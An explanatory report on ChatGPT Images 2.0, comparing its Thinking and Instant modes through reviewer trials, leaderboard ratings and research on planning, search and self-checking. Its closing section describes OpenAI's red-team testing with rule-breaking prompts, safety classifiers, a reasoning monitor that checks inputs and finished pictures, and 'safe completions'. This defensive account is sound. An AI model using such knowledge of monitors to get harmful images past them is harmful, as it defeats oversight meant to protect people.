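Reviewers and bloggers who tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in the days around its release on 21 April 2026 got polished posters, comics and infographics, but some of the pictures contained old news or invented facts. Of the trials below, only The Decoder's compares Thinking mode with Instant mode on the same prompt. Public votes put GPT Image 2 far ahead of its rivals at launch, but the voters were very probably judging it without Thinking mode.

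### OpenAI's own demonstrations

At a press briefing for the launch, Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT Images, uploaded a PowerPoint file about the company's product strategy. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text*, the system turned the file into a professional poster that kept its main data and original style and included the correct logos. In the launch livestream, OpenAI used Thinking mode to make a three-page manga from a selfie and a single prompt. Trilogy AI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* describes recurring characters and a stable visual style across the pages.

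If the poster and manga are typical, Thinking mode can read a complex document, pick out what matters and reuse a company's logos, and it can keep a character recognisable for three pages from one photo. A set of eight images leaves more chances for a face or a jacket to change. OpenAI chose both examples and could have tried the prompts beforehand, so they show that such results are possible, but not how many attempts a subscriber would need.

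### One prompt in both modes

Independent trials are more informative because the reviewers chose the prompts and published some of the failures. But each reviewer made only a handful of pictures, while OpenAI says people were making more than 3 billion a week with ChatGPT and the API by September. If a fault appeared in one picture in five, a reviewer who made three pictures would have about an even chance of never seeing it.

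The Decoder asked both Instant and Thinking modes for a photograph of a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger, while a horse rides an astronaut in the background. Training data probably contains many pictures of people on horses and almost none of the reverse, so a model can easily put the astronaut on the horse instead. The prompt repeats, partly in capital letters, that the horse is the rider, and both modes got this right. The reviewer thought the Instant picture looked slightly artificial and the Thinking picture looked more like a photo from a good camera.

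With one published picture per mode, the difference could be due to chance, since two pictures from the same mode can also differ in realism. The reviewer also presumably knew which mode had made each picture. If the difference is real, the language model may have caused it by adding details about lighting or the camera when it rewrote the prompt. The trial provides little evidence about planning, because the prompt already specified who rides whom, which was the hardest part to work out.

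### Correct lettering and wrong facts

*ChatGPT Images 2.0 Hands-On Test* summarises a test of Thinking mode by ZDNET's editor, who used a Plus account. The editor attached ZDNET's logo and asked for an infographic of a ZDNET article in the site's brand style. ZDNET restricts OpenAI's access to its pages, so the editor supplied the article as screenshots. The infographic had the right logo and colours, and its lettering was correct even in small print set at an angle.

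The facts were less reliable. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 Adds 'Thinking' to Generate Usable, Full-Page Graphics*, ZDNET also got a graphic that put the number of items at nine when the site had reviewed only five. Other mistakes included invented star ratings and a vendor that ZDNET had not reviewed.

These errors probably come from the same Thinking trials. If so, a failed search doesn't explain them, because the editor had supplied the article. A self-check that compared the picture with the screenshots should have caught the wrong number, so the system either didn't make that comparison or missed the error when it did.

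### Trials that leave the mode open

Several reviewers don't say which mode they used. VentureBeat's reviewer, who got access the night before the launch, requested a map of the Aztec, Maya and Inca empires at their greatest extent. The reviewer called the result "seemingly" accurate, with a fully legible legend, and knew of only one other image model, Nano Banana 2, that could do this. GPT Image 2 could have drawn the map from its training data, because the extent of these empires has long been known, so the result isn't evidence that the system searched the web. A map can also look convincing even if one of its borders is in the wrong place.

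In TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, the reporter asked for a Mexican restaurant menu. The result was good enough for a real restaurant, though $13.50 seemed too low a price for ceviche. Two years earlier, DALL-E 3 had responded to a similar request with dishes such as "enchuita" and "burrto". The comparison shows how much lettering improved between the two models, but users got the better lettering with or without thinking mode.

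Engadget's reporter tried the product before its release and asked for a tortoiseshell cat in the pixel-art style of the Pokémon games for the Game Boy Advance. The reporter liked the result and asked for the same picture with a transparent background. The new background was properly transparent, but the cat looked slightly different, so details can change in a single edit as well as across a set. The edit also took longer than the first picture or a four-page manga about the cat.

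### What Instant mode got wrong

GPT Image 2 doesn't seem to need Thinking mode for crowded scenes. In a trial without it, Willison used the API to request a picture in the style of "Where's Waldo?", with a raccoon holding a ham radio hidden in the crowd. At high quality and 3840 x 2160 pixels, the model produced a detailed scene with good wording and the raccoon at the bottom left. The picture cost about 40 cents.

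Factual accuracy was a bigger problem. In *I Tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 Using Google's Own Prompts*, a blogger with a free account tried prompts from Google's showcase in Instant mode on 29 April and checked the results. One prompt asked for a poster about a major sports or news event from the past week, but ChatGPT drew one about the Los Angeles Dodgers' victory in the 2025 World Series, about six months earlier.

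The poster looked like a magazine page, but the blogger found seven major errors. It named Shohei Ohtani as the most valuable player of the series instead of Yoshinobu Yamamoto. It reversed the winner and loser in four of the seven games, gave the team a batting average of .283 instead of .203, and wrongly described Ohtani as dominating the last game. Google's Gemini, which can search on its free plan, drew a poster about the previous day's Uber Cup badminton. The blogger found one major error in that poster, which was that it placed the tournament in China instead of Denmark.

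The World Series took place before GPT Image 2's knowledge cutoff, so missing recent data alone can't explain the errors on the poster. An image model can evidently reproduce the look of a sports page without getting its numbers right. A web search in Thinking mode could have supplied the correct scores, but the blogger didn't use that mode.

In another test, both products made a chart comparing three pairs of wireless earbuds. The blogger counted five errors among 12 specifications in ChatGPT's chart and two or three in Gemini's. These counts are approximate because the write-up lists only four of ChatGPT's errors and the blogger used another chatbot, Claude, to check the facts.

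The last test used the outline of a book chapter about Sega and Nintendo. Gemini summarised it correctly, while ChatGPT returned an infographic about the nutritional value of shredded chicken breast. ChatGPT's failure is consistent with press reports that turning files into visual explainers is a Thinking feature, though one user's failure could have other causes.

### Why a newspaper can contain old news

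Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* has the clearest published example of a problem with current information. Reporter Ina Fried asked for a fake newspaper called the "Smart Brevity Times", based on the latest Axios headlines. The first version used old articles. The second used the latest stories but looked more like a mock-up than a finished newspaper.

Old headlines can appear when the system doesn't search the web. GPT Image 2 then relies only on its training data, which ends in December 2025, so the headlines would be almost four months old or older. The user can fix this by explicitly asking for a web search.

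The system can also search but retrieve the wrong page, such as an archive or an outdated copy of the home page, so the headlines could be from any date. Asking it to search again might bring up the same page, so it would be safer to name the right page or paste in the headlines.

Axios doesn't date the articles in the first version, so either explanation is possible. Headlines from March would have shown that the system had searched, because they were too recent for the training data, but ones from 2025 would fit both explanations.

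The second version contained the right stories but presented them badly. More searching would not have helped. The user would have to describe the columns and typefaces in more detail or ask for edits. Fried's mahjong cheat sheet was also accurate but lacked polish.

ZDNET's infographic, by contrast, was well presented but contained factual errors. A user who needs a reliable picture therefore has to check the source, the facts and the drawing separately.

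### Reported waiting times

Li told reporters that Thinking and Pro are slower than the standard mode because they do more reasoning and searching. The reviewers give only rough times:

| Source | What the person made | Reported wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock, a marketing blogger | Infographics on the free plan | One minute each |
| TechCrunch | A complex picture such as a multi-panel comic | "Just a few minutes" |
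| VentureBeat | A finished picture for professional use | "An extra minute" |
| Axios | Various pictures | "Quite a while" |

Instant mode may therefore take about a minute and Thinking mode a few minutes. But these figures come from different people using different prompts, and none of the reviewers timed both modes on the same request. In September, TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* described the slower speed of Images 2.0 compared with Nano Banana 2 as "a bit frustrating" and reported that the new version was quicker.

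Thinking mode could still save time when a user wants a set of pictures. At Bullock's pace, making eight pictures in Instant mode takes eight minutes, plus the time to write eight prompts. If Thinking mode returned all eight in five minutes, the user would finish sooner.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where people compare AI models without knowing which ones they are looking at. A user enters a prompt, two models each make a picture, and the user votes for the better one. Arena then uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn many such votes into a rating for each model. Only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, which chess players know from Elo ratings, a model that leads by d points should win this share of its direct comparisons:

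win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

On 21 April, the day of the release, Arena's *Exciting news* (2026) announced that GPT Image 2 led all three Arena image rankings. The last column below gives the formula's result for each lead.

| Arena ranking | GPT Image 2's rating | Runner-up | Lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
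| Text to image | 1512 | Nano Banana 2 with web search | 242 | 80% |
| Editing one image | 1513 | Nano Banana Pro | 125 | 67% |
| Editing several images | 1464 | Nano Banana 2 | 90 | 63% |

GPT Image 2's 242-point lead was the largest Arena had ever recorded. It means voters should prefer its picture to the runner-up's about four times out of five. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked an OpenAI model only 29 points ahead of the best Google model, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

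### Whether the April lead included Thinking mode

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the winning entry as "gpt-image-2 (medium)". Medium is a quality setting in OpenAI's API, where the image model alone lacks Thinking mode's reasoning and search. The runner-up's entry is labelled "web-search", and Arena would probably have labelled GPT Image 2 the same way if it had also used search.

A VentureBeat report suggests otherwise. It says that OpenAI had tested the model on Arena for several weeks under the name "duct tape", and that early users admired its ability to research on the web. Some of them may have mistaken the model's fairly recent training data for search results, or the test version may have had a search tool. The label is better evidence about the ranked entry, so the lead very probably belongs to the image model alone, in which case it isn't evidence about Thinking mode.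 Even if the entry did use search, the vote compared OpenAI with Google, so it wouldn't show how Thinking compares with Instant.

The 242-point lead, a launch-day figure, was also provisional. Under its rules, Arena marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the public release. It updated GPT Image 2's score on 5 May to reflect votes from its full user base.

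The votes measure which picture people prefer, and voters have little reason to check every number in it. The blogger's Dodgers poster, with its wrong scores, might well beat a plainer poster with the right ones. Thinking mode's web search mainly improves facts, so voters can easily overlook its benefit. Keeping a character consistent across a set would also gain nothing in a vote on single pictures.

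### Rankings since the launch

GPT Image 2's rivals soon improved. On 10 August, Microsoft announced that its MAI-Image-2.6 model ranked second on Arena's text-to-image ranking (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). On 8 September, Arena added Sunburst and Flare, two versions of OpenAI's next image model, GPT Image 2.5.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate ranking based on blind votes. The ratings below are from late September 2026. The last column uses the same formula as above.

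| Model | Rating in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* | Expected win rate of GPT Image 2 against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1195 ± 9 | 47% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | 1189 ± 9 | 47% |
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1171 ± 9 | – |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1153 ± 11 | 53% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 ± 10 | 53% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1124 ± 8 | 57% |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1105 ± 9 | 59% |
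| Nano Banana Pro | 1100 ± 8 | 60% |

Sunburst and Flare are too close to rank. Voters preferred both to GPT Image 2, but only slightly. The change of image model in September therefore made a much smaller difference here than April's Arena lead might suggest.

GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 differed between the two websites. Arena's launch figures imply that it won 80% of comparisons, whereas the models' scores of 1339 and 1255 in a June version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* imply 62%. The websites have different voters and prompts, and they used different settings. Arena tested GPT Image 2 at medium quality and gave Nano Banana 2 web search. An expected win rate therefore describes one website's comparisons at one time and can't predict what every user will prefer.

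GPT Image 2's score fell from 1339 in June to 1171 in September, while GPT Image 1.5's fell from 1265 to 1105. Because the two fell by similar amounts, most of the change was in the scale, and the drop doesn't mean that GPT Image 2's pictures got worse. The gap between the two models shrank only from 74 points to 66.

A ranking that listed the same image model with and without Thinking mode could show what the mode adds. Artificial Analysis does something similar for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, which has a standard entry and an "agentic" one, a label that usually means a system plans and carries out several steps on its own. The agentic version scored 993 and the standard version 986, each with a margin of 8 points, so voters showed no clear preference. NVIDIA's system may work quite differently from OpenAI's, and the result doesn't show whether the agentic version is better at tasks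 that depend on recent facts.

Arena moved closer to such a test on 26 October, when it began counting image votes from its Agent Mode and let visitors filter for them. Its log up to that date has no separate entry for ChatGPT's Thinking mode.

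## Experiments on reasoning, searching and checking

To measure the effect of one step, such as writing a plan, researchers give an image model the same prompts with and without it. If the average score is higher with the plan, and the model and settings are the same, the plan is the likely cause. Many image models start from random noise, so some researchers also fix the seed, the number that determines this noise, to give both pictures the same starting point.

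In the experiments below, researchers added planning, search or self-checking to OpenAI's image models from outside, or worked with open models whose reasoning text they can edit. None of the experiments tests ChatGPT's Thinking mode itself, and ChatGPT has no documented switch that turns off only one of these steps.

Most of the experiments rely on an AI judge, a model that scores each picture. A judge can make mistakes or favour one kind of picture, so researchers usually compare some of its scores with human scores.

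### A language model rewriting prompts for GPT Image 2.5

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the test closest to Thinking mode. It contains 801 prompts that are very hard for current image models, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131. Under the strict score, a picture counts as correct only if it meets every hard requirement.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the prompts before GPT Image 2.5 drew them. This raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 out of 100. GPT Image 2 scored 10.2 without a rewriter, so the newer image model added about 5 points and the rewriter about 18. Plus subscribers probably used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT Image 2.5 in Thinking mode for most of September 2026.

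| Type of task | GPT Image 2.5 alone | With prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out an unstated result | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Text with exact requirements | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Consistency between parts of a picture | 9.8 | 27.2 |
| Quantities and precise measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 |

The largest gain was in tasks that require working something out. For the dice, a language model can choose 23 numbers with the right total and list them, so the image model only has to draw them. On spatial tasks, the strict score fell and a more lenient score barely changed. With only about 90 tasks of each type, the drop in the strict score may be due to chance.

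A second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised the overall strict score only from 14.9 to 15.1. Rewriting a prompt therefore doesn't help much by itself, and the gain depends on what the rewriter infers.

The judge in this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first marks the relevant objects with boxes or lines, and a program then counts or measures them. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. Without the markings, agreement on the questions that needed them was 68.4%. Hu and colleagues drop a task when the marking fails, which happens more often with weaker image models, so the scores of 14.9 and 33.0 may cover slightly different tasks. However, a gain of 18 points over several hundred tasks is too large to be chance.

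The gap between Instant and Thinking in ChatGPT could be smaller than this. Instant mode may also rewrite prompts, as OpenAI's Responses API does, which would make GPT Image 2.5 alone a weaker baseline than Instant mode.

### Written reasoning in visual puzzles

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, tested whether image models can work out an answer from pictures and then draw it. Their benchmark, RIG-Bench, has 2,000 puzzles in four families:

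- **Concepts:** the model sees six pictures that share an idea and draws a new example of it.
- **Transformations:** it sees an object before and after a change and applies the same change to another object.
- **Patterns and structure:** it fills in the missing cell of a grid, for instance, or draws the path through a maze.
- **Scenarios:** it draws the product of a chemical reaction, the next moment in a scene, or a new work in an artist's style.

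These puzzles require more inference than a typical poster request because their instructions never describe the correct picture, whereas ChatGPT users usually describe what they want.

Gemini 3.1 Flash judges each picture against the correct answer. It gives marks from 0 to 5 for visual quality (VQ), structural alignment (SA) and reasoning correctness (RC), which Liu and colleagues combine and rescale to a maximum of 100:

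score = 0.15 × VQ + 0.20 × SA + 0.65 × RC

Twelve people rated pictures for 500 of the puzzles, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was much weaker for some tasks, including geometric analogies (0.54). The judge comes from the same company as two of the models it scored. But Qwen3.5-27B, a judge from another company, matched the human ratings about equally well and ranked the models in nearly the same order, so bias towards those two models probably didn't determine the ranking.

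Liu and colleagues tested the older GPT Image 1, not GPT Image 2. They ran it once on each puzzle, without added reasoning, and it scored 43.8. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 64.6, and the best open model, FLUX.2, scored 31.3.

GPT Image 1 was also absent from the experiment on written reasoning, which used 200 puzzles from all four families. Each system first drew the answer directly. In a second condition, it wrote the answer in words and then drew a picture from that text. BAGEL, an open model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image did both steps themselves. In the other two systems, the language model Qwen3.5 wrote the answer and a separate image model drew the picture.

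| System | Direct drawing | After written reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 | +6.1 (3.3 to 9.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 59.1 | 66.5 | +7.4 (2.8 to 12.0) |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5 | 32.8 | 46.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Each is the middle 95% of the average changes found by repeatedly drawing 200 puzzles at random from the original 200, allowing repeats. Both intervals lie entirely above zero, so the gains probably don't depend on a few lucky puzzles. The estimates are still imprecise, since Gemini's gain could plausibly be 3 points or 12. The intervals also don't account for a judge that consistently prefers one kind of picture.

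The last two systems used the same language model and the same written answers, so the image model must be the reason only one of them gained. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the correct answer in words. Emu3.5 then scored 19.3 points more than with direct drawing. Qwen-Image-Edit gained only 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero, so even a correct plan helps little if the image model can't follow it.

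A single model can also reason correctly and then draw the answer incorrectly. In a smaller analysis of 100 puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gave the right answer in words to 80% of the mazes and similar puzzles it had perceived correctly, but drew only 20% of those answers correctly.

### What the reasoning text contributes

Written reasoning could improve an image by supplying facts, by planning the layout, or simply by giving the image model more words. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing only the "think block", the text a model writes before drawing, while keeping the prompts, image model and seeds fixed. "Conditioning" is the information that steers the image model.

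The main test used BAGEL and 215 prompts that describe something without naming it. One prompt described a bird that embodies French heritage. BAGEL reasoned incorrectly and drew a spaniel in a palace, but it drew the right bird when given a correct description. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored each picture from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer. Pictures made without reasoning text averaged 0.87.

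| Text in the think block | Average length in words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks about photography | 139 | −0.05 ± 0.04 |
| BAGEL's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 ± 0.06 |
| BAGEL's own name for the subject | 8 | +0.20 ± 0.05 |
| A sentence from another language model | 30 | +0.34 ± 0.05 |
| The benchmark's correct description | 37 | +0.64 ± 0.06 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Extra words alone didn't help. A single sentence from Qwen3-8B, an unrelated language model, worked about as well as BAGEL's own 131 words. BAGEL's reasoning added 0.61 points on prompts that BAGEL got wrong without it and nothing measurable on those it already got right.

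The judge scored the benchmark's short description well above BAGEL's reasoning. On 40 new prompts, however, two annotators found a difference of only 0.03 points, while the judge found 0.38. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that a short correct description does as well as the longer reasoning, and they warn against relying on one judge for differences of a few tenths of a point.

Xu and colleagues tested layout in a second experiment. The prompt might describe only a photo of a kitchen windowsill, while the reasoning text also specifies a green watering can, exactly two plants, a jar to the left of the can, and no cat. The researchers then changed one detail at a time, such as the can's color from green to pink or the number of plants from two to five.

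With BAGEL, stating a colour raised the share of pictures that got it right by 58 percentage points. Stating a number added 17 points, and stating a left-right position added only 2. Stating that an object was absent lowered the share of pictures that left it out by 13 points, although that drop could be chance. Moving the same sentences into the user's prompt helped only a little, so most of the problem was in the image model.

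SDXL, an older open model, processes only the first 77 tokens of its instructions, so some text never reached it. When Xu and colleagues cut longer plans to fit, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical.

The title's claim fits the three systems in the study fairly well, since the text helped mainly by identifying what to draw, but it goes too far as a statement about all image generators. Colours did pass from the plan to the picture, and Xu and colleagues describe the difference between colours and counts or positions as one of scale. An image model that can't count will also fail to follow a plan that specifies a count, however it uses the text. GPT Image 2.5 made better use of rewritten prompts in *GenOlympiad*, where its score for quantities nearly doubled. The study also doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary, because something still has to work out that the French bird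 is a rooster.

OpenAI says that Thinking mode plans an image before generating it. The experiments give stronger evidence that planning helps with facts and wording than with positions. Xu and colleagues didn't test GPT Image 2, but if it behaves similarly, a plan for the Larkhaven festival poster would more reliably put the right headline act on it than keep the heron on the left.

### When rewriting makes a picture worse

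A language model can also leave out part of a request. *AtelierEval* (2026) compares eight language models and 48 people as writers of image prompts. Its 360 tasks are split equally among loosely worded requests, lists of exact requirements, and pictures to imitate. Four image models, including GPT Image 1 but not GPT Image 2, generated pictures from the prompts. Each prompt produced four pictures, and only the highest-scoring one counted.

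The table shows the results for exact requirements. The last column gives the share of requirements that the written prompt actually stated.

| Prompt writer | Met by GPT Image 1 | Met by Flux.1 Pro | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original task text) | 69.6% | 32.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 38.6% | 37.5% |
| Novices | 62.8% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| Skilled users | 81.5% | 72.4% | 78.1% |

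GPT-5.2's prompts made GPT Image 1 much worse at meeting the requirements but helped Flux.1 Pro slightly. *AtelierEval* attributes this to a conflict between the outside language model and the one that already rewrites prompts for GPT Image 1. A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column, is that GPT-5.2 left out most of the requirements. That would lower GPT Image 1's score much more than Flux.1 Pro's, because GPT Image 1 could meet about 70% of the requirements when it received the full list, while Flux.1 Pro could meet only about a third.

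Under either explanation, a planning step can make the picture worse when the request was already precise. A ChatGPT user with a long list of requirements therefore has good reason to check the finished picture against the list.

Language models did better when they had a picture to imitate. With detailed instructions on writing prompts, the three strongest averaged 76.1% on GPT Image 1, compared with 70.4% for skilled users. Describing something they can see seems easier for them than turning a list of rules into a prompt.

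The judge, built on GPT-5.4, agreed with experts on 93.4% of the checks on pictures, so its errors are unlikely to explain a 22-point drop. But the 48 people who wrote prompts came mostly from a narrow demographic group, and *AtelierEval* warns that the judge may inherit the resulting bias.

### Self-checks can help or harm

According to press reports, Thinking mode checks its own output, but no published test measures how often this fixes a mistake. Liu and colleagues tested a similar step on BAGEL and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, using the same 200 puzzles as before. Each model reviewed its picture and tried to improve it, for one or two rounds.

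| Model and rounds of self-reflection | Score | Change from direct drawing |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, one round | 36.0 | +3.7 (1.3 to 6.3) |
| BAGEL, two rounds | 29.4 | −3.2 (−5.9 to −0.6) |
| Gemini, one round | 64.7 | +7.0 (2.6 to 11.2) |
| Gemini, two rounds | 67.3 | +9.4 (5.4 to 13.4) |

These changes differ from those you would get by using the direct scores in the earlier table. For example, Gemini's score after two rounds is 8.2 points above its earlier direct score of 59.1, but the reported gain is 9.4. Liu and colleagues compared the revised pictures with a direct baseline from the same evaluation pass, which works out at about 57.9. The judge's marks vary somewhat between runs, but a stricter or more lenient run affects both scores in the same pass, so the effect largely cancels out.

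One round of checking helped both models, but after a second, BAGEL did worse than with no checking. A revision can spoil a correct picture as well as repair a faulty one. For example, if 60 of 100 pictures are right at first, and revision repairs 10 faulty ones but spoils 15 good ones, only 55 are right at the end. Gemini evidently repaired more than it spoiled, although its intervals for one and two rounds overlap so much that the second round may not have helped.

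Other systems also show small or negative effects. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), the open model Step1X-Edit scored 14.1 with reasoning and 13.1 with both reasoning and reflection, but a one-point gap could easily be chance. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses reasoning, search, memory and feedback on its own pictures. Removing the feedback caused a relatively small drop in performance, which the paper attributes to the image model already being accurate.

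If the same holds for GPT Image 2, a self-check would help least with simple pictures that the model usually gets right. It would have more to correct in a crowded infographic, but the model would have to find a wrong digit among dozens of correct ones and fix it without changing the rest.

### Searching before drawing

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, tested GPT Image 2 with web search switched on. Their benchmark, Savanna, has 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, seven months after the model's knowledge cutoff. One prompt is for an image of a hotel dressing table with a bag on it, the face-shaped Schiaparelli that fashion model Winnie Harlow carried at the World Cup. To draw the bag correctly, a system has to find out what it looks like.

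An AI judge compares the object with a real photo and gives an identity score of 1 for a match, 0.2 for a partial match and 0 for a different object. A context score measures how much of the requested scene is present. The overall score is:

score = 100 × (0.8 × identity + 0.2 × context)

| Image model | How it got its information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Built-in search | 26.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Built-in search | 34.9 |
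| Nano Banana Pro | Built-in search | 26.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | SCOPE, a search system using GPT-6 Astra | 47.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ranger, a search system by Li and colleagues | 58.9 |

A picture with a perfect scene but the wrong object scores 20, so GPT Image 2's score of 26.4 suggests that it seldom drew the right object. Li and colleagues didn't test the model without search, so the result doesn't show how much searching helped. They also used the API, and ChatGPT's Thinking mode may search differently.

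The results for Nano Banana Pro are more informative because the image model stays the same. Its score more than doubled when Ranger supplied the reference pictures and a rewritten prompt. Ranger first reads about the object to identify it exactly. It then checks candidate pictures against those facts and against one another, and crops out distracting surroundings where necessary. Bad references helped much less. Nano Banana Pro scored 31.6 with references from another system, Unify-Agent, which found the right object for only 23% of the prompts.

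Savanna is harder than ordinary use because Li and colleagues kept only objects for which at least half of the image search results showed the wrong thing, such as last season's football shirt instead of the new one. They also trained Ranger on prompts made by the same method from earlier news, which may have given it an advantage. In a check of 100 pictures, the judge agreed with people on 98% of identity decisions and 94.5% of scene details. The judge's scale is coarse, since a picture with one wrong logo can get the same score of 0.2 as one that shares only a colour scheme with the real object.

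Searches can work better a few days after an item is released. Li and colleagues followed 50 newly released items and found a correct picture among the first eight results in 68% of searches on the first day and 80% after a week. A user who wants Larkhaven's new festival logo on a poster on the day of its release would do better to upload the logo.

Search can also damage a picture that the model could have drawn well without it. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) describes how retrieved pictures can distort shapes, blend identities and cause unwanted changes of style. It criticises systems that search for every prompt, even those the image model could handle without searching. Thinking mode reportedly searches only as needed, which avoids this problem if it correctly identifies which prompts need a search.

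Some studies combine searching with reasoning, so they can't show which one helped. *RS-Gen* (2026), for example, reports more accurate pictures after adding a joint reasoning-and-search step to an unchanged Qwen-Image model.

### Getting all eight pictures right

A set can fail because of one bad picture. As an illustration, suppose that each picture in a set of eight is right with a probability of 0.95 and that the errors are independent. The chance that all eight are right is:

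0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

If each picture in a set of eight had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about one set in three would contain at least one error. For nine sets in ten to be free of errors, each picture would need about a 98.7% chance of being right. The 95% figure is an assumption, as OpenAI hasn't published an error rate for Thinking mode.

Errors in a real set are unlikely to be independent, because the pictures share a plan. In the extreme case, the plan alone determines whether the pictures are right, so all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If each picture still had a 0.95 chance of being right, 95% of sets would be perfect instead of 66%. The average number of faulty pictures would stay at 0.4 per set, but they would all be in the remaining 5% of sets. This would help a user who needs a complete comic, but a user who wants only one usable picture out of eight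 would be better off with independent errors.

A shared plan can also affect the accuracy of each picture. If the Larkhaven plan spells every act's name correctly, each poster is more likely to be correct. If it contains last year's dates, the four wrong posters may look more trustworthy because they agree.

Even separate requests to GPT Image 2 can produce similar pictures. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), the model drew marriage and freedom three times each. Wedding rings and hearts kept appearing for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom. Such repetition helps keep a set uniform, but it can also put the same cliché or mistake in every picture. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) compares independent and coordinated prompt rewriting for GPT Image 2, but as ways to increase variety between pictures, not to create a recurring character.

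### Tests of consistency

*Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (2026) tests whether a sequence of movements stays consistent across the frames of a "motion sheet". Across 750 sheets, GPT Image 2 had the highest average score of the models tested, at 7.86, compared with 5.41 for the open model Z-Image-Turbo. The model can lay out a sheet's frames together because it generates them as one image. ChatGPT's sets consist of separate pictures, so a character has more opportunity to change between them.

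The deliberately difficult *GenOlympiad* tasks on consistency also use single pictures, such as a comic whose characters must keep the same hats, clothes and rings in every panel. GPT Image 2 got 8.8% of them fully right, and GPT Image 2.5 got 9.8%. The rise to 27.2% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available evidence that planning helps an OpenAI image model keep details the same.

Evidence on separate pictures comes from other systems. In *S2ED*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents divide a story into scenes, write down each character's fixed features and repeat that description in each prompt. The pictures were more consistent than those made with strong prompting or with planning by a large language model, according to both automatic measures and human judgments. The method does not require retraining the image model, so ChatGPT could use a similar one with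 GPT Image 2. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 systems on 900 examples that required continuing a story in pictures, narration and speech. Systems with a strong planning model were the most reliable, but they also differed from the others in other ways, so planning may not be the only reason.

Automatic judges are especially weak at this task. *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric for Evaluating Consistency in Subject-Driven Image Generation* (2026) tested one on pairs of pictures in which people had marked the inconsistent areas. The judge gave nearly every pair between 75 and 95 points, however badly the subject had changed. Such a judge could therefore give a high consistency score to a pair in which a jacket or face had changed.

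There is also no standard benchmark for keeping characters consistent in cartoon-style stories, according to *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026), which introduces one with six characters. A direct test of ChatGPT's sets would need many prompts that each ask for eight separate pictures, and people to check every recurring detail. It would also need a second version of each set, made one picture at a time in Instant mode with the same facts and reference images.

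## OpenAI's safety test of the two modes

For the April 2026 release, OpenAI tested Instant and Thinking modes with prompts written to produce pictures that break its rules. In each mode, about 99% of the images were harmless or would have been stopped by the safety filters. Thinking mode made far fewer harmful pictures than Instant mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of them.

### Checks before and after drawing

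Before a request reaches the image generator, safety classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and forbidden) check it against OpenAI's rules, and ChatGPT refuses any request that breaks them.

A separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, monitors the generator. It checks all input text and images and stops the process if any of them breaks the rules. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

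Checking the request alone would miss some problems. "Make him look badly hurt" could refer to a cartoon pirate or to a photo of a real politician, so the check has to include the uploaded picture to distinguish them. The check on the finished picture can catch harmful content that the image model added unprompted.

### Safe completion

The reasoning model is a further safeguard in thinking mode. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, a method the company calls "safe completions".

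OpenAI gives no example for images, but suppose someone asks for a realistic photo of Larkhaven's mayor taking a bribe. A filter would block the request. With safe completion, the system might instead draw a cartoon about corruption with an invented official, so the user still gets a picture on the same theme, but one that doesn't show a real person committing a crime.

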